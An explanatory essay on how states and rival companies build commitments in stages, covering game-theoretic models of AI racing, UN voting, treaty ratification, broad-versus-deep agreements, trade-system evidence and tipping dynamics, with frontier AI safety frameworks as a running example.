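# How smaller states and rival companies build shared commitments step by step

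## What is a step-by-step commitment, and who makes one?

A step-by-step commitment is a promise that a group of states or companies builds up over time because its members cannot agree on the full version at the start. A commitment is any public undertaking to do or not do something, from a pledge with no legal force to a treaty obligation. The group begins with a weak text or a few members, then strengthens the text or adds members later. Much of international environmental law grew this way, and so did some arms treaties. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been making safety promises that might or might not grow the same way.

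### The collective problem

Groups start weak because each member's own interests often conflict with the interests of the group. All countries gain if they all cut their emissions, but each one saves money by leaving the cuts to the others.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use numbers to rank the outcomes of a two-party case. Actors A and B each decide whether to hold back or race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every field. A higher number means a better outcome, and only the order of the numbers matters.

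| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they each end up with 2 when they could each have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

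In larger groups, the usual worry is free riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' commitments without making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says this happens when what members receive depends mainly on what others contribute, each loses more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. David Hume described the problem in 1739–40, using the example of neighbours draining a shared meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand are very unlikely to manage it because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

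Hume's two neighbours avoid free-riding because one man's choice affects the other's. Larger groups can try to recreate that link with a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if named others, or enough others, do the same. When B promises to act only if A does, A can no longer stay out and still expect B to contribute.

How bad the problem is depends on the payoffs, which people dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their table as the reasoning of those who favour racing, but they reject that reasoning for AI. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also hit the winner, and that winning may bring less than its advocates expect. On that view, the 4 is too high. If it were 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, A's best answer to restraint would be restraint (3 against 2.5), although its best answer to racing would still be racing. Roussel,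 Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this kind of situation "Trust". In their model of two rival states, it can arise when both are sufficiently afraid of losing control of a superintelligent AI, relative to what they hope to win. They concede that the room for a stable halt looks limited at present.

The small change from 4 to 2.5 alters what a first step has to achieve. At 2.5, a believable promise from B is enough to make restraint A's best choice. At 4, A races even when it is certain that B will hold back, so B's promise is not enough and somebody has to change the payoffs through penalties, lost trade or the prospect of retaliation. Retaliation can work if the parties can watch and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two AI firms to show how the threat of a future race can give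 both a reason to go slowly now.

### Widening, deepening and hardening

A commitment can grow in three ways. It widens when more members join. The United Nations had 51 member states in 1945 and now has 193. It deepens when the members promise more. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set out general objectives, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added specific obligations. It hardens when the promise becomes more binding. According to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding at first, but its provisions later became binding as customary law (rules that bind states through their general practice, without a treaty).

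Commitments can be binding to different degrees. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, reserve the word "hard" for obligations that are precise, legally binding and backed by a third party with authority over them, such as a court. Law is softer when any of these three features is weaker, so a binding treaty can still be soft if its terms are vague. They stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, so a weak text is not always a failed attempt at a strong one.

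Many treaties let a state join with a reservation, a declaration that certain provisions will not apply to it. This brings in members by letting them promise less. An optional protocol instead lets some members of a treaty take on further obligations among themselves without binding the rest. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has had one since 1966.

### How states put a position on record

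The UN General Assembly keeps the fullest public record of where each state stands, which one needs to know to tell whether a commitment is growing. Each member has one vote and can vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away. Abstentions are recorded, but under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* only yes and no votes enter the count. Most questions need a simple majority of those votes. Important ones, such as peace and security, the budget or the expulsion of a member, need two-thirds. A tied vote leads to a second vote within 48 hours, and the proposal fails if that vote is also tied.

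A decision can pass with votes from less than half the membership. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council with only 93 of its 193 members in favour. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Russia’s Suspension from the Human Rights Council*, 76 states abstained or stayed away, which leaves 24 against, including Russia. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, or two yes votes for every no, so 93 was more than enough. It would have failed if 23 of those 76 states had voted no.

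That two-to-one ratio is useful to anyone building a majority in stages. Persuading an opponent to abstain means the sponsors need two fewer yes votes, while persuading an abstainer to vote yes adds only one. Under a simple majority, the two moves are worth the same. In practice, nearly all important resolutions pass, and governments care about the tally chiefly for what it signals.

Abstaining and staying away have the same effect on the count but send different signals. Newspapers list abstainers and tend to overlook absentees. When the Assembly adopted a resolution on Ukraine that the United States opposed, most articles reported the 65 abstentions and few mentioned another 16 states that were absent, according to *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). An absence is also harder to interpret. The government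 may have wanted to avoid offending anybody, its mission may have had too few diplomats to cover the meeting, or it may have lost its vote over unpaid dues. Neither choice always protects a state. Before the 2022 vote, Russia warned that it would regard even an abstention or an absence as "unfriendly". A government with second thoughts can tell the UN Secretariat afterwards how it had meant to vote, and the meeting record will note it. Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* traces this practice back to the mid-1950s.

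The UN General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means only that no member asked for a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* distinguishes this from unanimity, since a state can let a text through and still put its reservations on the record. If 192 members agree on the text but one requests a vote, there is no consensus. Each delegation can therefore block consensus, and many use this power to extract concessions. The power is limited because, as the United Nations' *Action Phase* explains, a majority that loses patience can call a vote, win it and withdraw the concessions. Joining a consensus is weaker evidence of support than voting yes, because some governments that join would have found it difficult to vote in favour.

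Co-sponsoring is at the other end of the scale. The state that drafts a resolution invites others to sign a form before the Assembly acts on the text. Those that sign give the resolution strong public support and share control of its wording. The sponsors decide which revisions to accept, while anyone else who wants a change has to propose an amendment to the whole Assembly. A government can therefore move from voting no to abstaining, then to voting yes, and then to co-sponsoring. Many resolutions come back regularly with only small changes, so these shifts can be followed over decades, as in the Assembly's repeated votes on suspending the death penalty.

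### Resolutions and treaties

A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding, even if it passes unanimously. Within the UN, only the Security Council can adopt resolutions with legal force. A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement that states conclude under international law, intending to create legal rights and duties.

States usually join a treaty in two stages, signature and ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as a willingness to continue the process, plus a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The gap between the two stages gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs,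 and it can be long. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it. A state that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty among many states normally takes effect only after a fixed number have ratified it, and some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among them. States that ratify early make a conditional commitment, because the treaty does not bind them until enough others ratify. If drafters require the most powerful states to ratify, any one of those states can block the treaty for everyone by refusing. If they do not, the treaty can take effect without the states whose behaviour matters most. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, took effect without any nuclear-armed members.

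### Why the less powerful work in groups

Small states cannot impose terms on anyone, but they are numerous. The Forum of Small States, an informal grouping convened by Singapore, has 108 members with populations near or under 10 million, enough for a majority of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) points to other assets. A small foreign ministry can concentrate on one subject until larger ones defer to it, as Costa Rica's did on small arms before the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. Its diplomats get asked to chair negotiations because they seem less threatening. Several small ministries can share work that none could do alone by agreeing on a common position, which all members of a group state or vote for together. Countries with large enough markets can also set conditions for selling to them, and a government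 known for fair dealing can more easily win others' support.

In 2022 Liechtenstein led a resolution requiring the UN General Assembly to meet within ten days of any veto by a permanent member of the Security Council. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution leaves the veto intact and only requires the Assembly to hold a debate, so it is a fair example of what small states can and can't get. Small states face the same limits in court. Nicaragua won its 1986 case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the United States never paid the reparations. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014, and the court dismissed the cases. Lupel and colleagues count both episodes as important precedents. That is a generous reading, and they wrote in partnership with Singapore's UN mission, which has an interest in that conclusion.

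Second-rank companies, which compete with the market leaders but don't determine how fast the industry moves, are in a similar position, except that they have no assembly to vote in. Their assets are customers, technical staff and reputation. A company that adopts an expensive safety rule alone may lose business to the others, but if a dozen adopt the same rule, buyers may come to expect it and regulators can copy it.

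A further difficulty in AI is that restraint by a company well behind the leaders may not directly improve safety. Leaving carbon in the ground helps the climate whoever does it, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If the model is roughly right, a lagging company's promise can improve safety only by influencing the leaders, who may be more willing to slow down if nobody is about to overtake them.

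### A first step or a substitute

Those leaders are the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main commitments are safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework might name the ability to give a novice real help making a biological weapon, describe the tests for that ability, and list the security measures and limits on release that follow if a model has it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, and developers have since both added to their pledges and cut them back.

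By the standards of treaty law, this is about as soft as a commitment gets. Optimists would answer that the Universal Declaration was soft too. They hope each step will make the next one easier and going back harder. Sceptics can point to Shaffer and Pollack (2010), who argue in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states sometimes adopt soft law to undermine existing hard law. A weak pledge can also do damage unintentionally, if it satisfies the public and the people who wanted something stronger stop pressing for it. When does a weak first step lead to a strong commitment rather than replace one? The two kinds of pledge may look exactly alike on the day of signing.

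## Why start with a small group instead of everyone?

A group that can't get a strong commitment from everybody can start with a weak text or with a few keen members. Many international organisations began with far fewer members than their designers hoped to include eventually. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that starting this way can lead to deeper cooperation in the end.

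Their argument depends on three assumptions. First, states differ in how much cooperation they want. Second, the members of a treaty vote on a single level of cooperation that applies to all of them. Third, states come to want more cooperation over time, and this change is faster among reluctant states than among keen ones. Growing trade or better information about environmental damage, for example, could cause this shift.

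### An open treaty among 31 states

In a group of 31 states that decides by a two-thirds majority, changing a treaty takes 21 votes. If the states are numbered from the keenest (1) to the most reluctant (31), supporters of a deeper treaty need states 1 to 21, so they have to win over state 21. Opponents who want to weaken it need states 11 to 31, so they have to win over state 11. If the treaty's current level of commitment lies between what states 11 and 21 want, neither side has the votes and the level stays where it is.

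If all 31 states join at the outset, the treaty starts near the level that state 16, the one in the middle, would choose. Preferences then shift, and state 16 and most of the others soon want more than the treaty requires. But the treaty doesn't deepen until state 21 wants more too, because the members can outvote only the ten states that are more reluctant than state 21. From then on, the treaty deepens only as fast as state 21 wants it to.

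### Three founders and nine states

Downs and colleagues also consider nine states, where three keen ones start without the others. As an invented example, suppose the nine want cooperation levels of 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 10, on a scale that stops at 100, and that each shift in preferences halves the gap between each state's preferred level and 100. The first shift moves the most reluctant state from 10 to 55, but the keenest only from 90 to 95. Suppose also that the members change the treaty in small steps, again by a two-thirds vote.

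| | At the start | After one shift | After two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to all nine | 9 members at 50 | 9 members at 70 | 9 members at 85 |
| Treaty founded by three | 3 members at 80 | 5 members at 90 | 9 members at 90 |

The open treaty starts at 50, the middle state's choice. Deepening it takes six votes, so it then moves to the level the sixth state wants, which is 70 after one shift and 85 after two. The three founders need only two votes, so their treaty is set at the level the second state wants, first 80 and then 90.

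After the first shift, the founders can safely admit two more states, but not three. Only the two keenest states want 90 or more, since the third founder wants 85. In a group of five, weakening the treaty takes four votes, and only three members would vote for it. In a group of six it still takes four votes, which the third founder and three newcomers could supply. So the founders wait until the second shift, after which the third founder wants 92.5 and the fourth state wants 90. Four members will then defend the level of 90, and the founders can let everyone in because the other five states can't reach the six votes they would need in a group of nine.

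Majority voting protects founders because weakening the treaty takes a two-thirds vote, which its defenders can block with more than a third of the votes. This protection lasts as long as they admit newcomers slowly enough for earlier entrants to come to support the commitments they joined under. Requiring unanimity would protect existing commitments even better, but it would also give every newcomer a veto over strengthening the treaty.

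It also follows that founders should admit a state only when its contribution now is worth more than any depth of cooperation they would lose. They gain nothing by admitting it today for what it will contribute in ten years, because they can admit it then, when it will want more cooperation and be less likely to lower the level they have set.

However, a club that leaves out reluctant states loses whatever cooperation they would have offered, as Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*. If outsiders do nothing, the three founders provide 240 units at the start (three times 80), against 450 from the open treaty. They are still behind after the first shift, by 450 to 630, and move ahead only after the second, by 810 to 765. Even that lead may not last, because one more shift would take the sixth state to 92.5, and both treaties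 would then deepen to the same level. With these numbers, the small start never makes up for its early losses. It does better when reluctant states would hold an open treaty at a low level for a long time, or when their preferences stop moving before they catch up with the founders.

### Europe and the environment

The European Union, the obvious real-world example, began in 1958 as a community of six states and grew to nine in 1973, twelve in 1986, fifteen in 1995 and 28 in 2013. Over the same decades it went from a customs union to a single market, and then to a common currency for most members. Gilligan notes that it started small partly because some other Western European governments did not want to integrate as far as the six. States that joined later had to accept the rules earlier members had made.

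Downs and colleagues find support for their argument in the EU's growth and in twenty environmental agreements. They conclude that large organisations that started small tend to become deeper than those that started with many members. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, summarise the result a little more cautiously, as evidence that growth in stages explains the depth of the EU and of some environmental institutions.

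Twenty agreements is a small sample, and a selection effect is hard to rule out. Governments that start a small, demanding group might have cooperated deeply anyway, and small agreements may deal with easier problems. The EU is a single case with other possible explanations. Gilligan mentions one in which size is an advantage, because when members share the cost of something they all use, more members can provide more of it. He also suggests that the EU partly avoided the problem of a diverse membership by dropping some uniform rules and letting members recognise each other's national standards instead.

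### When members can promise different amounts

Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy level. Suppose two states care about a shared sea and a third doesn't. The two can agree to pollute very little, while the third promises a modest cut. Including the third state gives the other two no reason to pollute more, because it wants to keep polluting but has no wish for them to do so.

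In Gilligan's model, a treaty can set a different pollution limit for each state. Each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its loss is the square of the gap between its own pollution and its preferred level, plus the squares of all the other states' pollution. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and a limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect, and members punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. If any invited state refuses, a proposer is again chosen at random and bargaining continues.

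In his numerical example, four ordinary states each prefer to emit 1 unit and a heavy polluter prefers to emit 2.

| | Proposer | Each of the other three ordinary states | Heavy polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Treaty without the heavy polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the heavy polluter raises total pollution by more than half, and the three ordinary states that did not write the proposal pollute three times as much as they would if it were included. When the heavy polluter is included, its cut makes everyone else better off, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts and still get their agreement. In this model, adding a member never makes the other invited states cooperate less, although the proposer itself may pollute a little more.

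Gilligan acknowledges that the heavy polluter would do better outside the treaty, where its loss is 0.55, than inside, where it is 0.74. It signs only because the model doesn't let the other four go ahead without it. If it refuses, everyone keeps polluting while the talks continue. Real treaties rarely wait for every state to ratify, which leaves room for free riding. So Gilligan shows that a reluctant member need not weaken a treaty, but he assumes away much of the difficulty of getting that member to join.

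His objection also has less force when an agreement is meant to set a single level for all members. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, and members of a customs union have one external tariff. When the European Community introduced its common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. A total ban on a weapon also requires the same commitment from every member.

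Stone and colleagues think uniform rules are the normal case. Governments set their contributions to the United Nations by formula, and they usually cut tariffs or emissions by common percentages, because bargaining over a separate quota for each country is slow and expensive. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did give countries different targets, but Stone and colleagues note that negotiators reached them by arguing over general rules, such as which base year to use and how much credit to give for forests. They concede that a leading state able to tailor its demands to each country could get everyone to take part. They and Gilligan therefore agree on much of the logic but disagree about how often tailoring happens. Gilligan stresses that the ozone agreements permitted members different amounts, while Stone and colleagues treat a ban on producing ozone-depleting chemicals as a uniform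 policy.

### How much the leading state matters

Stone and colleagues find a trade-off between breadth and depth in a model without voting. A leading state decides how much effort to demand and which states to include. The same effort is equally burdensome for every member, but larger states produce more with it. If a member fails to contribute, the whole group stops contributing for a few rounds as punishment.

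Effort is as much of a burden for a small state as for a large one, but a small state's effort adds less. Small states are therefore the first to drop out when the leader asks for more. A powerful leader tends to ask for more, so it ends up with a narrower group that does more than the broad group a weaker leader gets.

Stone and colleagues tested this on thousands of randomly generated sets of states. They held the combined size of the other states at 2 and raised the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. Where most of the other states were small, the effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the group's share of those states' combined size fell from 44% to 32%. Where there were fewer other states and they were closer in size, the effort rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the share fell from about 62% to 54%. These figures are averages, and in one of the three examples they work through in detail, a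 larger group always goes with a higher demand, so there is no trade-off. They predict that stronger leaders get deeper cooperation from smaller groups, but they had not yet tested this against real agreements.

A very powerful leader also has trouble enforcing the rules, because it would lose so much by stopping its own contribution that nobody believes it will. Stone and colleagues give the example of foreign aid in the early Cold War, which the United States provided almost alone. It could credibly make its aid depend on its allies' contributions only once their economies had grown. Institutions that detect cheating sooner help with this problem, and in the model they make cooperation broader and deeper.

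Downs and colleagues would have smaller states start with the keenest partners. But on Stone and colleagues' account, a group whose largest member isn't very large should expect to start with many members and shallow commitments, and it may be a mistake to copy the demanding clubs that great powers build.

### What happened when the trade system grew

World trade rules allow a more direct test, because economists can measure their effects as well as read their terms. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from features such as their size and the distance between them. If two members trade more than the model would predict without the agreement, the extra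 trade is an estimate of the agreement's effect.

The main analysis covers 681,086 yearly trade flows between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. It accounts for lasting features of each pair and for yearly changes in each importer and exporter. When the GATT had ten members, two of them traded about 20% more with each other than they otherwise would have. By around 1964, when it had about 60 members, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The WTO raised trade between members by about 48% when it had 98 members, but by 2005, when it had about 148, its effect was also too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller regional and bilateral trade agreements had a much larger average effect than either the GATT or the WTO.

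Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let each new member hold up further deepening. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that power, but any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so until only one judge remained in December 2019, too few to hear an appeal, which required three. The negotiations that began in Doha in 2001 ended in stalemate after 14 years. Around a hundred members did agree to deeper commitments when they created the WTO, but this took some eight years of talks and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

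The evidence of a declining effect is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. In the main analysis of the full period, the estimated decline in the GATT's effect is about the size of its margin of error. Under a stricter method that also keeps pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT has no positive effect at any size, so there is nothing to decline. Under an older and more generous method, the GATT has a large effect that shrinks but never disappears. The WTO's effect fades under all three methods, at least when its years are analysed separately.

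Economists don't agree about the average effect either. Rose's *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (2003) found little sign that members trade differently from outsiders. Subramanian and Wei's *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (2007) estimated that the WTO increased world trade by about 120%, with more of the benefit going to industrial countries that participated actively.

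That unevenness suggests another explanation for the decline. Membership rose almost every year, so the effect of numbers is hard to separate from other changes over time, including who was joining and on what terms. Former colonies of GATT members joined with little more than a formality. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, studied countries from 1950 to 2006 and found that those that opened their markets most in order to join gained the most trade from membership, while those that did little or nothing to join gained none. If so, the GATT's average effect could have fallen because it admitted many countries on easy terms, even if those countries did not hold back the rest.

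That would fit Downs and colleagues' advice about admission quite well. It would also be compatible with Gilligan, who never claimed that a treaty gains from a member that promises nothing. He cites the GATT as a treaty whose founders invited states widely and did not worry about dilution. Bearce and colleagues accept that it was both the broadest and the deepest trade agreement of its day, and add that the few studies comparing agreements when they were created have found little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth. The problem seems to come later, when an organisation with a consensus rule keeps growing and then tries to do more.

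### If preferences do not move

The sequential argument depends heavily on reluctant states changing their minds. Suppose the nine states from the earlier example always want 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 10. The three founders hold their treaty at 80. If they let everyone in, the six most reluctant states can vote it down to 60, but the fourth state, which wants 60, will block anything lower. That is still deeper than the 50 they would have got by starting with everyone, but the treaty has lost a quarter of its depth, and a state that wants 10 has little reason to join at either 60 or 80. Founders who foresee this will keep the group small, so the treaty will stay deep but cover only three of the nine states.

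A small group could give outsiders a reason to join even if their views don't change. In Stone and colleagues' model, when members can keep the benefits of cooperation to themselves, every state chooses to contribute, including the small ones. Trade agreements can do this by offering lower tariffs only to members. A climate agreement can't keep outsiders from benefiting from a cooler planet, so it depends much more on reluctant governments becoming more willing, or on a separate reward or penalty.

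Members can also come to want less cooperation. The two-thirds rule then slows the change, since weakening a treaty takes as many votes as deepening it, but it can't stop a member from leaving. Britain stayed out of the European Community at its founding, joined in 1973 and left the EU in 2020. In voting models, members are bound by the result, which fits a legislature better than a treaty.

Starting with a small group may not be the best choice, even if the group grows. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a coalition can start small and become large. In this model, countries are better off under broad, shallow agreements that end sooner than under narrow, deep ones that last.

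Keeping a reluctant state out could delay the change the founders are waiting for. If taking part makes governments keener, by giving them experts, officials and industries with a stake in the agreement, then excluded states will change more slowly. But membership does not guarantee quick change. India joined the GATT in 1948 as one of the most protectionist states in the world, and did not begin to open its economy on a large scale until 1991.

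## When does one actor's commitment lead others to commit?

A founding group can grow only if its promises give outsiders a reason to follow, but the chance to free-ride often encourages them to stay out. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, which last only if no member would gain by leaving. In both of his models, such agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

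### Why a coalition can stop at four

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) later set out a simple version. Each of 20 countries can make one cut in its pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and benefits every country, including that one, by 1. No country cuts alone, because the cost of 3.5 exceeds its own benefit of 1. If all 20 cut, each gains 20 at a cost of 3.5, leaving it 16.5 better off.

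The model assumes that countries that sign a treaty decide together what is best for the group and always keep their word. Three members would not cut, because each would get a benefit of 3 at a cost of 3.5. Four would, because each would get a benefit of 4, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because a country that left would lose its 0.5 gain when the other three stopped cutting.

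With five members, each gains 1.5. If one leaves, the other four still find it worth cutting, so the leaver gets 4 without making a cut itself. It therefore leaves, and the coalition settles at four. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country.

The 16 countries outside gain 4 each, eight times as much as each member. All 20 countries together gain 66, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if everyone cut. Changing the cost changes the coalition but doesn't help.

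| Cost of a cut | Stable coalition | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all 20 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |

In Barrett's model of 20 countries, when cuts are cheap, two countries will make them whatever the others do, so the other 18 can leave the cutting to those two. When a cut costs nearly as much as it is worth to the whole group, cutting is worthwhile only if 19 countries take part. Each of the 19 then knows that the treaty would collapse without it, but the treaty gains them very little. Barrett concludes that large coalitions hold only where cooperation adds little. He counts the near-universal ozone treaty as an example, because he thinks the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have banned the chemicals on its own.

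Barrett works out how large a group of countries that meet repeatedly can be before its members would rather renegotiate than punish a cheat. With these numbers, the limit is again four. All 20 countries could agree to stop cutting for good if anyone cheats, and that threat would keep everyone in line if they believed it. But if one country did cheat, the other 19 would each gain 15.5 by continuing to cut without it and nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would have a strong reason to forgive.

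Stricter policing of members would not help either. Some scholars of international law argue that states generally keep their treaties because they respect the norm of doing so, and that penalties are hardly needed. The model likewise assumes that every member complies, but the coalition still stops at four because other states lack a reason to join.

The example is pessimistic partly because of its assumptions. All its countries are identical, and none of them can keep outsiders from benefiting. Most importantly, one country's cut doesn't make another's more worthwhile. Making the countries different may not be enough to change the result. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that stable coalitions, when they existed, were still very small. More hopeful accounts assume that each step changes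 what the next actor stands to gain.

### Thresholds and broken chains

A country in that example loses 2.5 by cutting on its own account, however many others cut. In many other situations, people will commit once enough others have, and the number they need is called their threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Joining is safer in a larger crowd, but some people need more company than others. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 join.

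If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot would end with one rioter. A newspaper would probably report a radical crowd in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

A stalled commitment is therefore poor evidence of what the governments outside it want, because most of them may be willing to join even if none is in a position to join next.

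The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter also considers a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the chain stops after about four people join, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The average is the same in both cases, but with the wider spread, a few more people are willing to join early, and that is enough to keep the chain going.

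Unlike the actors in this model, real people and governments sometimes act before their usual conditions are met, perhaps because a new leader takes office. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran the model with people who occasionally join too early or drop out for no good reason. A little of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to a single missing threshold, because someone could fill the gap by chance. It could even start a chain in a group where nobody would normally go first. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so randomness should help the 193 members of the United Nations more than it helps a handful of frontier developers.

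### The member that tips the rest

If a chain of commitments has stalled, a tipping set could restart it. Heal and Kunreuther (2012), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, define a tipping set as the smallest group of actors that can bring in everyone else by changing their own behaviour. In one of their examples, ten countries each choose whether to join a treaty. Staying out is worth 0.91 to country 1, 1.82 to country 2, and so on up to 9.1 for country 10. For each country, joining is worth the number of other countries that have joined.

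At the start nobody has joined, so joining is worth nothing and everyone stays out. Suppose country 10 joins anyway. Country 1 can now get 1 by joining instead of 0.91 by staying out, so it joins. Country 2 then sees two members and joins too, because it would get 2 instead of 1.82. Countries 3 through 9 follow one by one for the same reason.

Only the country with the most to gain from staying out can lead the rest to join. If country 5 joins, for example, countries 1 to 4 follow, but country 6 would get only 5 by joining and 5.46 by staying out. This complicates the strategy of starting with the keenest states, since those states may never be enough to bring in the rest.

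The example is also flawed because Heal and Kunreuther treat full membership as stable. Once all ten countries are in, country 10 gets 9 by staying but could get 9.1 by leaving. If it leaves, country 9 gets 8 by staying and 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves too, and the others follow in turn until nobody is left. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep paying country 10 slightly more than 0.1. That payment is small for what it achieves, but a tipping member that knows its position could ask for much more.

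In one model of a climate treaty, a tipping set (a group of countries whose joining leads the rest to join) exists under certain conditions. Joining must cost less as membership grows, while the cost of staying out must hold steady or rise. Once enough countries have joined, staying out must cost the remaining countries more than joining would. Outsiders in the model benefit from a stable climate as much as members do, so much of the cost of staying out has to come from a penalty, such as a carbon tariff on their exports.

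The spread of unleaded petrol shows how one country's commitment can lead others to commit without penalties. The United States moved first, and paid to find a substitute for lead and to work out how engines had to change. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars in America, so they had to build engines for the new fuel anyway. Other countries then needed only to adapt their refineries. Italian refineries and petrol stations adapted several years before Italy formally switched, because many German tourists arrived by car and needed unleaded fuel. Nobody has formally studied the Italian case, but the official switch probably cost very little by then.

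The European Union's climate policy shows that a large and willing first mover may not be enough to get others to commit. The EU cut its own emissions and recruited other governments, but many still did not follow, so it cannot by itself be a tipping set (a group whose commitment leads the rest to commit). Heal and Kunreuther thought the EU and China together might be one. European subsidies and new Chinese factories had helped cut the price of solar panels from $8 per watt of capacity to under $2 in two years.

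### When early action makes later action cheaper

Falling costs are central to the argument of Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, who thinks that free riding is often not the main obstacle. In the usual account, an actor *i* gets this from collective action:

gᵢ(A) = vᵢ[P(A)] − cᵢ(a)

Here A is everybody's action added together, and P(A) is the amount of the shared good that it produces. The value that actor *i* places on that amount is vᵢ, and cᵢ(a) is the cost of its own contribution, a. Hale adds bᵢ(a), the benefit of the contribution that goes only to the contributor:

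gᵢ(A) = vᵢ[P(A)] − cᵢ(a) + bᵢ(a)

His first condition is that acting brings private benefits. A city that closes a coal plant, for example, gets cleaner air whatever other cities do. The second is that preferences vary, so that for at least a few actors the private benefit and the value of the shared good together exceed the cost. Those few will act without waiting for anyone. The third is that early action makes acting more worthwhile for everyone else, because as A rises, the cost c falls and both the private benefit b and the value v rise.

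Suppose each of the 20 polluting countries also gets a private benefit from cutting, worth 2.6 to country 1, 2.5 to country 2, and so on down to 0.7 for country 20. Country 1 will now cut even if no other country does, because its total benefit is 3.6 and its cost is 3.5. If each cut lowers the cost of every later cut by 0.1, country 2 then gets 3.5 at a cost of 3.4, and the remaining countries follow in turn without a treaty. If each cut lowers the cost by only 0.04, only the first two countries cut, because country 3 would get 3.4 at a cost of 3.42.

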